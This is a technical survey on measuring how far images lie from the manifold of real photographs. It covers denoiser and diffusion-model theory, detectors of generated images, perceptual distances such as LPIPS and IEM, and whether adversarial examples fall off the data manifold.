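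The simplest replacement for the set of real images is the training set. In *ManiFPT*, Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024) find the training image nearest to a generated one, subtract it, and call the difference an artifact. They do this with pixel values, with the strengths of the gratings that make up the image, and with learned features, which are 2,048 numbers that a trained network computes from each image. A classifier trained on these artifacts was more accurate than earlier methods at identifying which generator had made an image.

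The length of an artifact is a poor measure of distance, however, because the nearest training photograph usually shows a different scene. Even a new, ordinary photograph therefore gets a large value. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph is 10 units along the surface from the nearest training image, and we shift each of its 3,072 values by 8/255 in a direction perpendicular to the surface. The shift has a length of 1.74, so the photograph's true distance from the surface rises from 0 to 1.74. By Pythagoras's theorem, its distance to the training image rises only from 10 to 10.15, or 1.5%. This estimate mostly measures the gaps between training images. If distance is measured in a network's learned features instead, nearby images are more likely to show similar things, but changes that don't affect the features add nothing to the distance.

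An autoencoder trained on real images can approximate the set of real images, including those that lie between the training examples. Its encoder F compresses an image x into a short code, and its decoder G expands the code back into an image. The images that the decoder can produce form a surface, and the reconstruction error ‖x − G(F(x))‖ estimates the distance from x to that surface. This estimate can be too large, because G(F(x)) is on the surface but may not be the point nearest to x.

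Bar, Mor Yosef and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this on a circle of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, with many training points on one part of the circle and few on the rest. An autoencoder trained to remove noise returned points up to 0.147 away from the circle, with larger errors where training points were rare. An unusual but real photograph could get a high reconstruction error for the same reason. Bar and colleagues then trained another network to output the distance itself, and moved each point down that network's gradient in small steps, with an extra pull towards the parts of the circle with many training points. This reduced the largest error to 0.060. But the distance network learns from the autoencoder's reconstructions, so it can reproduce their errors, and it becomes less accurate far from the surface. The extra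 pull also means that a point may not end at its nearest point on the circle.

Even a perfect autoencoder measures an image's distance to the set of images its decoder can produce, which may differ from K, the set of real images. If the code is too short to describe gravel, real photographs of gravel get a large error. A code long enough to describe almost any image gives almost all of them a small error, including unrealistic ones.

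Another method, called inversion, drops the encoder and searches the latent space of a generator G directly, adjusting the code z by gradient descent to minimise ‖x − G(z)‖. It suits GANs, which usually have no encoder, but the search can stop at a point that isn't the nearest. Suppose the generator draws the ellipse described above, lying on its side, and x is 0.2 units above its centre. The nearest point is the top of the ellipse, 0.8 units away. A search that starts on the lower part moves to the bottom and stops there, 1.2 units from x, because every small step from the bottom increases the distance. Starting from several codes reduces this risk without removing it. Even a perfect search would miss any real image that the generator cannot produce, and BigGAN has only 128 numbers to describe each photograph within a class.

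A denoiser estimates the distance without searching. The estimate is the length of the denoiser's correction to x, ‖x − x̂(x)‖, which is called the residual. By the Miyasawa-Tweedie formula, the residual equals the noise variance t times the length of the score. Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, interpret denoising as approximate projection. The approximation requires a noise level σ (the square root of t) for which σ√D is close to the true distance. If σ is much larger, the denoiser averages over many different images, so its correction also includes the detail it has blurred away.

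Permenter and Yuan also analyse an ideal denoiser for a finite set of images x₁, x₂ and so on. Its correction is exactly the gradient of

−σ² · log Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

which is a smoothed version of half the squared distance to the set. As σ shrinks, the nearest image dominates the sum and the denoiser returns that image. A denoiser that fitted its training set perfectly would therefore be no better than a search for the nearest training image.

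A zero residual alone does not prove that an image is real, because the residual can also be zero on the medial axis, outside the set. For the picture of two half-bright hearts, the ideal denoiser at low noise averages the two equally near images, which gives back the same picture. This tie is unstable, since brightening one heart slightly makes a low-noise denoiser return the image with that heart. The residual is also zero at the centre of an evenly populated circle.

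### A flat surface and a noisy photograph

The relation between residual and distance is simplest when the data lie on a flat d-dimensional subspace. Split a noisy image y into a part u along the subspace and a part v perpendicular to it. Every clean image has v = 0, so an ideal denoiser sets v to zero. It also moves u towards higher density along the subspace, by t times the gradient of the log-density there. The squared residual is therefore

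‖y − x̂(y)‖² = ‖v‖² + t² · ‖∇ log p(u, t)‖²

The length of v is the distance from y to the subspace. For a smooth density, the second term vanishes as the noise variance t approaches zero, so at low noise the denoiser returns the projection of y onto the subspace, and the length of the residual equals the distance.

If d is much smaller than D, a random perturbation is almost entirely perpendicular to such a subspace, because its squared length divides evenly, on average, among the D independent directions. With d = 20 and D = 3,072, the directions along the subspace get 20/3,072 of the squared length, or 0.65%, and the perpendicular directions get 99.35%. The square roots of these shares give the lengths, so the perpendicular part is 99.7% as long as the perturbation and the part along the subspace is 8% as long. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the two parts are at right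 angles. Permenter and Yuan prove a similar result for curved surfaces. If σ√D is small compared with the reach, the point on the surface nearest to a noisy image differs from the original image by at most about √(d/D) times the noisy image's distance to the surface.

The share of the noise perpendicular to the surface depends on the surface's dimension, d. The perpendicular part has 82% of the noise's length when d = 1,000, but 15% when d = 3,000. The residual therefore misses most of the noise in the densely textured photographs to which Guth and colleagues assigned nearly full dimension.

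Camera noise moves a photograph off an ideal surface in the same way. In a CIFAR-10 image, independent noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255 has a length of about √3,072/255, or 0.22, and with d = 20 nearly all of it is off the surface. The adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues found averaged about 1.7 levels per pixel value, so slight grain can take a photograph as far from the surface as an adversarial change. JPEG compression also alters most pixels. It rounds the strengths of patterns within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and its errors depend on the picture, so they are not spread evenly across all directions.

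A useful distance therefore needs a scale below which deviations don't count. A denoiser's noise level acts as such a scale. In *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) assume for their proofs that images lie exactly on a surface, and argue that images lying only near one behave the same way if the noise level is well above the data's thickness. In *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025), a network trained to denoise a rough torus projected points onto a smoother surface when the training noise was stronger. But stronger noise can also remove real detail and take images beyond the reach. If s is the thickness of the data in each direction, the noise level σ must be much larger than s, and σ√D must be smaller than the reach. For D = 3,072, the reach must therefore be many times larger than 55s, which may not be true for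 photographs.

Deciding whether an image is real from its distance also requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the camera. In the flat example, nearly every photograph from a camera with noise of one brightness level lies between 0.21 and 0.23 from the surface. Photographs from a camera with noise of two levels lie at about 0.43. A threshold of 0.3 would accept nearly all photographs from the first camera and reject nearly all from the second.

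A single noisy image may be enough to estimate an unknown noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser without giving it the noise level σ, then estimated σ by dividing the length of the denoiser's residual by √D. This works when the intrinsic dimension of clean images is much smaller than D, because most of the noise then lies along directions in which clean images don't vary. In an artificial test, they put a mixture of two Gaussians on a plane, computed the most likely noise level for single noisy points, and used these estimates to generate new points from the mixture. This succeeded when the whole space had 500 dimensions but failed when it had only two, because the estimates were too inaccurate.

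With this method, the residual followed the noise level closely throughout generation on photographs of celebrity faces. In ordinary diffusion models, however, the scheduled noise level can differ from the noise left in the image. *Enhancing Sample Generation of Diffusion Models using Noise Level Correction* (2024) reports a mismatch between the schedule and the distance to the surface, most significantly in the late steps, when the image is nearly finished. A diffusion model's step number is therefore an unreliable substitute for a measured distance.

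### Whether diffusion models recover the surface

A denoiser that fitted its training images perfectly would reproduce them, so its success on new photographs depends on how it behaves between the training images. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, attribute this success to smoothing. Diffusion models learn the score, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the paper models a trained network as the exact score of the training set, averaged over a small neighbourhood of each point. This is equivalent to averaging the log-density instead of the density.

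The flat case shows why the logarithm matters. If all training images lie on a flat subspace, the log-density after adding noise is

log p(u, v) = (a function of u) − ‖v‖²/(2t)

up to a constant. Averaging over random shifts with mean zero smooths the function of u, which spreads probability along the subspace into the gaps between training images. In the second term, it only adds a constant, so the density falls off just as steeply away from the subspace as before. Averaging the density itself would instead blur it in every direction. Farghly and colleagues prove the flat result exactly for smoothing that is the same everywhere, and an approximate version for smooth, compact, curved surfaces. The curved version assumes that the density on the surface has a positive minimum and that the reach is no smaller than some positive number.

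Farghly and colleagues show that a model can generate images on different surfaces through the same training points, depending on the kind of smoothing. For example, the four corners of a square lie both on the square's outline and on a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of a side is on the outline but 0.29 from the circle. With only these four points, either distance is defensible. More points would rule out one of the surfaces, but photographs are sparse in pixel space, so many surfaces may fit them about equally well.

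If the true surface is fixed, theory predicts that a diffusion model learns its position before it learns the density along it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When Scores Learn Geometry*, prove that for small noise variance t and points close enough to the surface K,

log p(x, t) ≈ −dist(x, K)²/(2t) − ((D − d)/2) · log(2πt) + log p₀ + C

where p₀ is the density along the surface at the nearest point, and C depends on the curvature but not on t. As t shrinks, the distance term grows like 1/t, while the density term stays the same. Errors in the score therefore matter far less for the position of the surface than for the density. If the error grows more slowly than 1/t, the generated images concentrate on the surface in the limit. Recovering the right density along the surface requires the error itself to go to zero. If it stays constant instead, the images can follow any smooth distribution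 on the surface.

Li, Shen and colleagues found signs of this difficulty even on an ellipse. At σ = 0.01, a standard sampler with a trained score produced points whose distribution differed substantially from the data's. Their theorem assumes a compact, smooth surface without edges and a positive density on it. It also requires a bound on the score error at every point of a region around the surface, whereas training reduces only an average error. They analyse the error in the final distribution but don't track how errors build up over the sampling steps.

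Log-probability is a poor measure of distance at realistic noise levels, even though the distance term dominates as the noise level approaches zero. Suppose we move a 64 by 64 greyscale photograph off the surface by two brightness levels per pixel and evaluate its log-density at a noise level of one. The distance term lowers the result by 4,096 · 2²/2 = 8,192 nats. Guth and colleagues found that the log-densities of ordinary photographs span about 32,000 nats. An off-surface picture of a plain scene can therefore easily have a higher log-density than an unaltered photograph of gravel.

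The score avoids much of this problem, because differentiating removes terms that don't change with small movements of x. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that within half the reach, an ideal denoiser returns the nearest point with an error proportional to the noise variance. For data spread evenly over a circle of radius 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the ideal denoiser moves a point at radius 1.2 to radius 0.996 rather than 1, because it averages over a short arc. The estimated distance is therefore 0.204 instead of 0.2. Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised training process, with an infinitely wide network and unlimited data, converges to the ideal denoiser. Their result assumes a compact surface without edges and a smooth density with positive lower and upper bounds.

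Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, allow much larger errors in the score and ask only whether generation ends on the surface. They prove that it does for the most common form of continuous-time diffusion sampling if the error is less than 50% of the score's length at every point and noise level. Near the end of generation, when the remaining noise level is σ, the distance to the surface is at most about σ√(D − d) times a slowly growing logarithmic factor. This rate is close to the best possible because σ√(D − d) is the typical off-surface length of the remaining noise. The proof assumes that the surface is compact, smooth and without edges, and that the density on it stays between two positive bounds.

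Real samplers take a limited number of steps. For steps that shrink by a fixed ratio, Alieva and colleagues prove a separate result that holds for any relative score error below 100%. If each step covers half the remaining time and the error is at most 50%, their bound on the average distance shrinks by almost 11% per step, or by a factor of ten in about 20 steps. The bound contains a constant whose size they do not give for photographs. The hard part of the proof is handling the medial axis, where the direction to the surface is ambiguous. Early in generation, the score pushes points towards the average of the data, which is often close to the medial axis, much like the centre of the circle. Alieva and colleagues show that the random noise added at each step makes a point unlikely to stay too close to the medial axis.

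These theorems make it plausible that a diffusion model can recover a surface from an imperfect score, but they assume that the images lie on one. Even the heart images do not quite satisfy the assumptions, because their manifold has edges where size and position reach their limits. For photographs, the assumption of a single low dimension is also in doubt. Even if a diffusion model recovers the surface, the image it generates from a given image need not be the nearest real one, so running the model does not by itself measure the given image's distance from the set of real images.

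### Telling generated images from photographs

Generated images are a practical test because they can look like photographs without having come from a camera. *Detecting Generated Images by Fitting Natural Image Distributions* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) treats generated images as points slightly off the manifold of natural images. The difference between a generated image and its nearest natural image is perpendicular to the manifold, so the paper looks for a quantity that changes in perpendicular directions but not along the manifold.

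Their method, ConV, uses DINOv2, a network trained on natural images to produce similar features for an image and an altered copy of it. Zhang and colleagues regard these alterations, which include small geometric changes, colour changes and blurring, as movements along the manifold. ConV alters an image 20 times at random and measures how much its features change. A large change suggests that the image is generated. ConV needs no generated images for training. A second version, F-ConV, adds a normalizing flow trained on the features of both natural and generated images to push the two groups apart.

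In theory, this score is zero on the manifold and positive elsewhere, but the theory gives no rule for converting the score into a distance. In practice, real photographs do not score exactly zero, because their features also change somewhat when they are blurred or recoloured.

Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs with pictures from nine generators, including BigGAN and the diffusion model DiT. They also compared photographs from the LAION collection with 1,000 frames from videos by OpenAI's generator Sora. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a method ranks a random generated image as more suspicious than a random photograph, so guessing scores 50. AEROBLADE uses the reconstruction error of the autoencoder from a latent diffusion model, a model that generates codes and decodes them into images. DIRE trains a classifier on a diffusion model's reconstruction errors,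 and FatFormer is another trained detector.

| Method | BigGAN | DiT | Average of nine generators | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE | 44.4 | 85.9 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| DIRE | 51.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| ConV | 92.8 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| FatFormer | 98.8 | 86.9 | 93.7 | 90.0 |
| F-ConV | 98.9 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

The two methods based on reconstruction error do little better than guessing on average. AEROBLADE probably succeeds with DiT because DiT makes its pictures with a decoder similar to the autoencoder's, so the autoencoder can reproduce them more accurately than it can reproduce photographs. The generated pictures are closer to the decoder's surface than real ones are, and AEROBLADE detects them by this smaller distance. BigGAN does not use such a decoder, and AEROBLADE does slightly worse than guessing on its pictures.

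ConV's results also depend heavily on the network that stands in for the manifold. ConV averaged 62.8 on the ImageNet test with the smallest of four versions of DINOv2, 87.1 with the version in the table, and 86.0 with the largest. The images were the same each time, so their true distances from any fixed set were too.

Ordinary processing makes generated images harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues applied JPEG compression, blur and noise to photographs and generated images. ConV held up best among the methods they compared. A detector called NPR, which relies on relations between neighbouring pixels, did well on clean images but much worse on processed ones. Compression and noise disturb those relations in photographs too.

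Zhang and colleagues describe current generators as producing highly realistic images, but they did not test how well people can identify these pictures as generated. Where viewers do take them for photographs, the results show that an image can look real and still differ measurably from photographs. A detector may recognise a generated dog from the fine texture its generator leaves, even if the dog's anatomy, lighting and surroundings are all possible. A threshold strict enough to exclude such pictures would also exclude many counterfactual images that a person would find believable, because researchers usually make those with the same kinds of generator. Zhang and colleagues also found that images from newer generators deviate less from natural images in DINOv2's features, so the same threshold would exclude fewer pictures as generators improve, even if the scenes in them become no more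 possible.

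## The distance between two images

A search that used only an image's distance from the set of real images could return any photograph of the target class. For example, if the question were why a classifier calls a picture a cat and not a dog, the search could return a photograph of an unrelated dog. In Wachter and colleagues' proposal, "closest" refers to a second distance, d(x, x′), between the original image x and the changed image x′.

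A small d(x, x′) is not evidence that x′ is realistic. If x is a real image, the distance from x′ to the set of real images is at most d(x, x′), but adversarial changes are also small. Even this upper limit is not guaranteed when the two distances use different measures, for example when d compares features and the distance to the set compares pixels.

### Shifting a fence by one pixel

The simplest choice for d is the pixel distance ‖x − x′‖. For example, a grey picture of a fence, 32 pixels square, might have upright bars four pixels wide that alternate between dark (0.2) and bright (0.8). Moving the fence one pixel to the right changes one column in every four, so 256 of the 1,024 pixels change by 0.6 each. The distance between the two pictures is √(256 · 0.36) = 9.6.

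| Change to the picture of the fence | Pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Every pixel altered by 8/255, as an adversary might | 1.0 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 grey levels | 3.2 |
| Fence moved by one pixel | 9.6 |
| Fence replaced by uniform grey (0.5) | 9.6 |

Shifting the fence produces a distance three times as large as noise that anyone would notice, and exactly as large as erasing the fence. A fence is an extreme case because it has so many edges, but a one-pixel shift produces a distance of 3.4 even in a picture with a single edge of the same contrast running from top to bottom. Large movements cause the opposite problem, because once a bright heart on a black background no longer overlaps its old position, moving it farther doesn't increase the distance.

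Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) demonstrated the problem on CIFAR-10 in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. They cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 training images, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and looked for the nearest original window. In one example, a two-pixel shift, which hardly changes the picture, made a different photograph the nearest.

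People are much less sensitive to such shifts. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 participants pairs of photographs side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants said yes in 80.7% of trials with a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of trials with identical images, even though they knew that some pairs might be shifted.

### Distances from a network's features

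Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared images by what happens inside a neural network. Their distance, LPIPS, passes both images through a network that somebody has already trained, usually to classify photographs. Each layer of the network turns an image into a grid of positions with a list of numbers, the features, at each position. LPIPS scales every list to length 1 and computes

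d(x, x′) = Σ over layers of [ average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (a − a′)‖² ]

where a and a′ are the two scaled lists at a position, and w ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own weight. A large weight makes a feature count for more. Because the formula adds squares, LPIPS need not obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two images can exceed the sum of the distances through a third.

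Human judgements determine the weights. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them in a dataset called BAPPS, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses as a benchmark. In the main task, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original. The distortions were blur, noise, compression, warping and the errors of image-processing networks. Each choice took about three seconds. Zhang and colleagues used small patches to keep attention on low-level differences and away from what the picture shows. In a second task, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same.

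Averaged over six test sets, the pixel distance agreed with the choices 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, an older measure that compares small patches and averages the results, agreed 63.1% of the time. Unweighted features from three classification networks agreed 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. Two people agree with each other 73.9% of the time. A method can score higher than that, although the figure is often taken as the ceiling. If four people in five prefer the same version, a method that picks it scores 80%, whereas a randomly chosen person scores only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average.

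Fitting the weights raised agreement with people by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing programs. Retraining the whole network on the judgements reduced agreement on those outputs. Most of the agreement thus comes from features that the network learned for another purpose. Networks trained without labels did about as well as classifiers, while untrained ones were little better than the older measures. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that agreement with people rises with a classifier's accuracy up to a threshold and falls beyond it.

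Later distances use human judgements about larger differences. DreamSim, from 2023, learned from synthetic pictures that differ in content as well as texture. Its dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 groups of three images with human similarity scores, according to *DiffSim* (2024). But people's judgements depend on what they attend to. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked which of three images was the odd one out in a named respect, such as colour, pose or background. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS and DreamSim, which give the same distance whichever respect is named, reached 46.2% and 50.5%. The distance that Wang and colleagues trained, TPIPS, takes the respect as a text prompt and comes within 2.8 points of the human figure. The closest counterfactual image may therefore be undefined until someone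 specifies which respects matter.

All these judgements record which image is closer, but not how much closer. The search for a counterfactual adds d to the classifier's error, so the size of d matters as well as the order. *UniSlider* (2026) tested whether distances match the size of perceived changes in 15 scenes. It asked people which of two edits had changed an image more, and built a scale of perceived change from their answers. DreamSim and TPIPS matched the scale best, followed by LPIPS. Each distance matched the scale about as well in size as in rank, which is reassuring, though 15 scenes is a small sample.

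### Where the features mislead

A network that faint changes can fool may not measure faint changes reliably. *R-LPIPS* (2023) points out that distances built on deep features inherit the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes along with their strengths. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people cannot see often reverse which of two images a distance ranks as closer. In *LipSim* (2023), an attack on 500 ImageNet photographs produced copies that looked identical to the originals but had an average DreamSim distance from them of about 0.6, a large value on a scale where an exact copy scores 0.

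Smaller failures occur without an adversary. Ghildyal and Liu shifted both distorted patches in BAPPS by one pixel, but not the original, and counted how often this reversed which patch a distance placed closer to the original. For patches 64 pixels on a side, the order reversed in 12.27% of samples with the pixel distance, 6.79% with LPIPS and 1.63% with PIM, the distance from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020). Ghildyal and Liu suspect that training on neighbouring video frames, which often differ by small shifts, helped PIM. They also roughly halved the rate for LPIPS by redesigning its network, without reducing its agreement with human judgements.

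These attacks inflate the distance between images that look alike. A counterfactual search instead makes d small, so it favours visible changes that the features miss. Even a distance that agrees closely with human judgements on a fixed set of distortions gives little protection against this, because the search can produce changes outside that set.

### Paths on a generator's surface

Another approach measures how far one must travel from one image to the other while staying among images that a generator can make. Let g be a generator that turns a code z of d numbers into an image of D numbers. Its Jacobian J(z) has a row for each pixel value and a column for each number in the code. A small step v in the latent space changes the image by about J(z)v, and the squared length of that change is vᵀG(z)v, with

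G(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

This table G is the pullback metric. It is an example of a Riemannian metric, a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point. If M is some other rule for small changes to an image, for instance one based on features, the pullback metric becomes JᵀMJ. A path γ(t) through the latent space, with t running from 0 to 1 and velocity γ′(t), has the length

L = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

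and a shortest path is called a geodesic. To find one in practice, Zaher and colleagues place a chain of codes between the two ends and adjust them until the sum of the squared differences between successive images (or their features) is as small as possible. For a fine chain this gives a path that is locally shortest and has evenly spaced steps.

A globe makes a good small case. Let the code be latitude and longitude and the "image" a point on the Earth's surface in three dimensions. For a sphere of radius 1, with angles in radians, the Jacobian gives

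G = [ 1, 0 ; 0, cos²(latitude) ]

so a degree of longitude at 60° north covers half the ground that it covers at the equator. Consider two places at 60° north, 120 degrees of longitude apart. The straight line in latent space follows the parallel and is about 6,670 km long. The geodesic climbs to about 74° north and is 5,710 km long. The straight line in the outer space, which corresponds to blending two images pixel by pixel, is a tunnel of 5,520 km. It is the shortest of the three, but it leaves the surface.

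Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, used an early and much simpler measure. They built a photo editor around GANs trained on classes such as shoes and handbags, and wanted each edit to stay close to the starting picture. They replaced the perceptual distance between two generated images with the squared distance between their codes, ‖z₁ − z₂‖². This treats the latent space as flat, so the shortest sequence of images between two codes comes from evenly spaced points on the straight line joining them. Zhu and colleagues justified the substitution by observing that nearby codes often give similar pictures. The measure is fast enough for interactive editing, but it depends on how the generator arranges its codes, so which of two pairs of images is closer could differ between generators that make exactly the same images.

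The pullback metric removes this dependence, since relabelling the codes changes J and the steps in compensating ways, but it keeps the faults of the measure used on the images. If the generator slides the fence smoothly, blending each edge column from its old value to its new one, a slide of one pixel has length 9.6, the same as before. The lengths add up along a longer slide, so the path's length does reflect how far the fence has moved, but the pixel distance still determines the length of each small step. Zaher and colleagues make the same objection to pulling back pixel distances or the features of an ordinary classifier, and use robust classifiers instead. A path for a real photograph also has to start from the generator's nearest version of it.

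### Comparing scores at every noise level

Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data*, derive a distance from the density of images alone, with no human judgements and no latent space. Two images count as close if the log-probability slopes in similar ways around them. Let n be Gaussian noise with variance t in every pixel, and s(y, t) the score of the noisy images. The Information-Estimation Metric, or IEM, adds the same noise to both images, takes the squared difference of the two scores, averages over the noise, and integrates over noise levels:

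IEM(x₁, x₂)² = ∫ E‖ s(x₁ + n, t) − s(x₂ + n, t) ‖² dt

with t running from a smallest variance t₀ to infinity. (Ohayon and colleagues write the same integral in terms of 1/t.) By the Miyasawa-Tweedie formula, a trained denoiser supplies the scores. They prove that the IEM is symmetric, is zero only for identical images, and obeys the triangle inequality.

For Gaussian data the integral has a simple answer. If a single variable has variance λ and mean μ, its noisy version has variance λ + t and the score is −(y − μ)/(λ + t). For two points a distance Δ apart, the mean and the noise cancel from the difference, which leaves Δ/(λ + t) up to its sign. With t₀ = 0,

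∫ Δ²/(λ + t)² dt = Δ²/λ

If there are several uncorrelated variables, their terms add up. A rotation makes correlated variables uncorrelated without changing the IEM, so the same sum applies to them. The result is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference in units of the data's standard deviation in that direction.

Suppose two variables have variances 1 and 0.1. A step of 1 has an IEM length of 1 along the first and √(1/0.1), or 3.16, along the second. Taking both steps gives √11, or 3.32, compared with an ordinary distance of 1.41. If the second variance shrank to zero, so that the data lay on a line, any step off the line would be infinitely long. The smallest noise level, t₀, prevents this by changing each term in the squared length to Δ²/(λ + t₀). With t₀ = 0.1, the two steps have lengths 0.95 and 2.24.

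Moving off a thin set of images therefore produces a large distance, which is desirable in a counterfactual search. But the Gaussian formula depends only on the difference between the two points, not on where they lie. Two points far from any data can be as close together as two points in the middle of the data, so the IEM does not measure realism either.

### Tests against human judgements

Ohayon and colleagues trained a denoiser on ImageNet and compared the IEM with people's ratings of distorted photographs in the standard collections TID2013, LIVE and CSIQ. The IEM's rank correlation with the ratings was competitive with that of the best distances trained on human labels. The smallest noise variance was 4, for pixel values between −1 and 1, so even the weakest noise had a standard deviation equal to the range from black to white. If photographs were Gaussian, the IEM with this setting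 would give less weight to broad changes in light and shade, which vary greatly between photographs, and would weight fine detail almost evenly.

The same distance did poorly on a collection of textures, where people are expected to find two different pieces of the same brick wall more alike than a sharp and a blurred copy of one piece. A variant that also takes account of the difference in log-probability, used with a far smaller t₀, beat every competitor on the textures except DISTS, a distance designed with textures in mind, but did poorly on the other three collections. A third version, which learned from human judgements how to combine the two kinds of information, did well on all four collections. Ohayon and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the variant or the noise range. The IEM needs no labels for training, but somebody still has to pick settings that suit human vision,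 and those settings depend on the kind of comparison.

They also tested how the distances behave under optimisation. They added noise to a photograph, then adjusted the result to minimise each distance to the original while holding the pixel distance fixed. Minimising the older distances, including LPIPS, left unnatural artefacts even when the pixels differed from the original by only about 14 grey levels (root mean square). Minimising the IEM gave clean pictures that kept the original's structure, even at about 80 levels. This result is directly relevant to counterfactual search, but the comparison was not quite even because the IEM needed a special schedule that moved from heavy noise to light, much as a diffusion model does when generating an image. Some of the clean appearance may come from that schedule.

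### Two peaks and the gap between them

Ohayon and colleagues found that when data come from a mixture of two separate Gaussians, the IEM from a point in one group to a point in the other can be smaller than the IEM to a point in the gap between them. For example, in one dimension, if half the data come from a Gaussian centred on −5 and half from one centred on 5, both with standard deviation 1, numerical integration gives an IEM of about 1.8 between the two centres, but about 3.9 from either centre to the midpoint at 0.

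At low noise levels the surroundings of the two centres are almost identical, because the score on either side of each centre points back to it. The difference between the surroundings contributes to the integral only when the noise is strong enough to merge the groups. If noise moves the midpoint slightly left or right, the score points further in the same direction, which happens at neither centre.

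The IEM can still separate groups. In another example, a standard clustering method recovered two long, narrow groups lying side by side when it used the IEM, but failed when it used ordinary distance. It is also reasonable to place a clear picture of one thing nearer to a clear picture of another than to a ghostly blend of the two. But this behaviour weakens the reason for including d in a counterfactual search. An image from a quite different group could count as a small change if the density around it has a similar shape, and an unusual but possible intermediate could count as a large one.

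| Distance | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | the two images | whether people would notice the change |
| LPIPS, DreamSim | a trained network and human judgements | visible changes that barely affect the features |
| Plain latent distance | a generator and a code for each image | how much the image changes per step in the code |
| Geodesic of a pullback metric | a generator, codes and a measure of small image changes | details the generator cannot make, and whatever the measure misses |
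| IEM | a denoiser and a range of noise levels | a move between groups with similar surroundings |

The distances also differ greatly in how much computation they need. The pixel distance takes one subtraction, and LPIPS takes one pass of each image through a network. A geodesic requires optimising a chain of images. Ohayon and colleagues used 512 noise levels for each IEM, though 128 gave the same results. A search that recomputes d after every adjustment repeats this computation hundreds of times.

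## Whether adversarial examples lie outside the set of real images

Wachter and colleagues suggested only informally that adversarial images fall outside the space of real ones. By 2018 the idea had become a widely accepted theory, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) reported in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. It makes two claims:

1. Adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.
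2. Classifiers get them wrong because they lie off the data manifold.

Even if adversarial examples lie off the manifold, that may not be what causes the errors, because they may differ from photographs in some other way that matters more. If being off the manifold is the cause, then other changes that take an image equally far from it should also cause errors, and images on the manifold should not cause any.

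### Pockets, tilts and dimples

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of extremely low probability, so densely scattered that there is one near almost every photograph. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example shows that a classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but it doesn't explain why training should produce such a classifier.

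Pockets that arose by accident in one network would also be unlikely to appear in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested each on adversarial examples made for the other. At their original size, the changes made to fool one network raised the other's error rate to only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes by more than half raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The weak spots therefore depend partly on what the two halves have in common.

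Goodfellow and colleagues argued, without reference to the manifold, that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results. Many tiny changes, each with the same sign as its weight, can then add up to a large change in the total. Tanay and Griffin object that the total for the unaltered image grows just as fast with the number of pixels. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, and the changes needed to fool a linear classifier remained as visible as before. They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image has static in its left half, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The shortest way to change the classifier's answer is to turn the black half grey and then white, which would also change a person's answer.

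Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the tilt of the decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs a classifier puts in different classes. Suppose the data lie in a plane, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.001 vertically, and a vertical line through the centre separates the classes. Tilting the line hardly changes how the data are classified, because they have almost no height. Tanay and Griffin calculate that increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of normally distributed data. But for a point one unit from the centre, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. The shortest path to the tilted boundary is almost vertical, and it ends about 150 times as far from the horizontal axis as the data usually lie.

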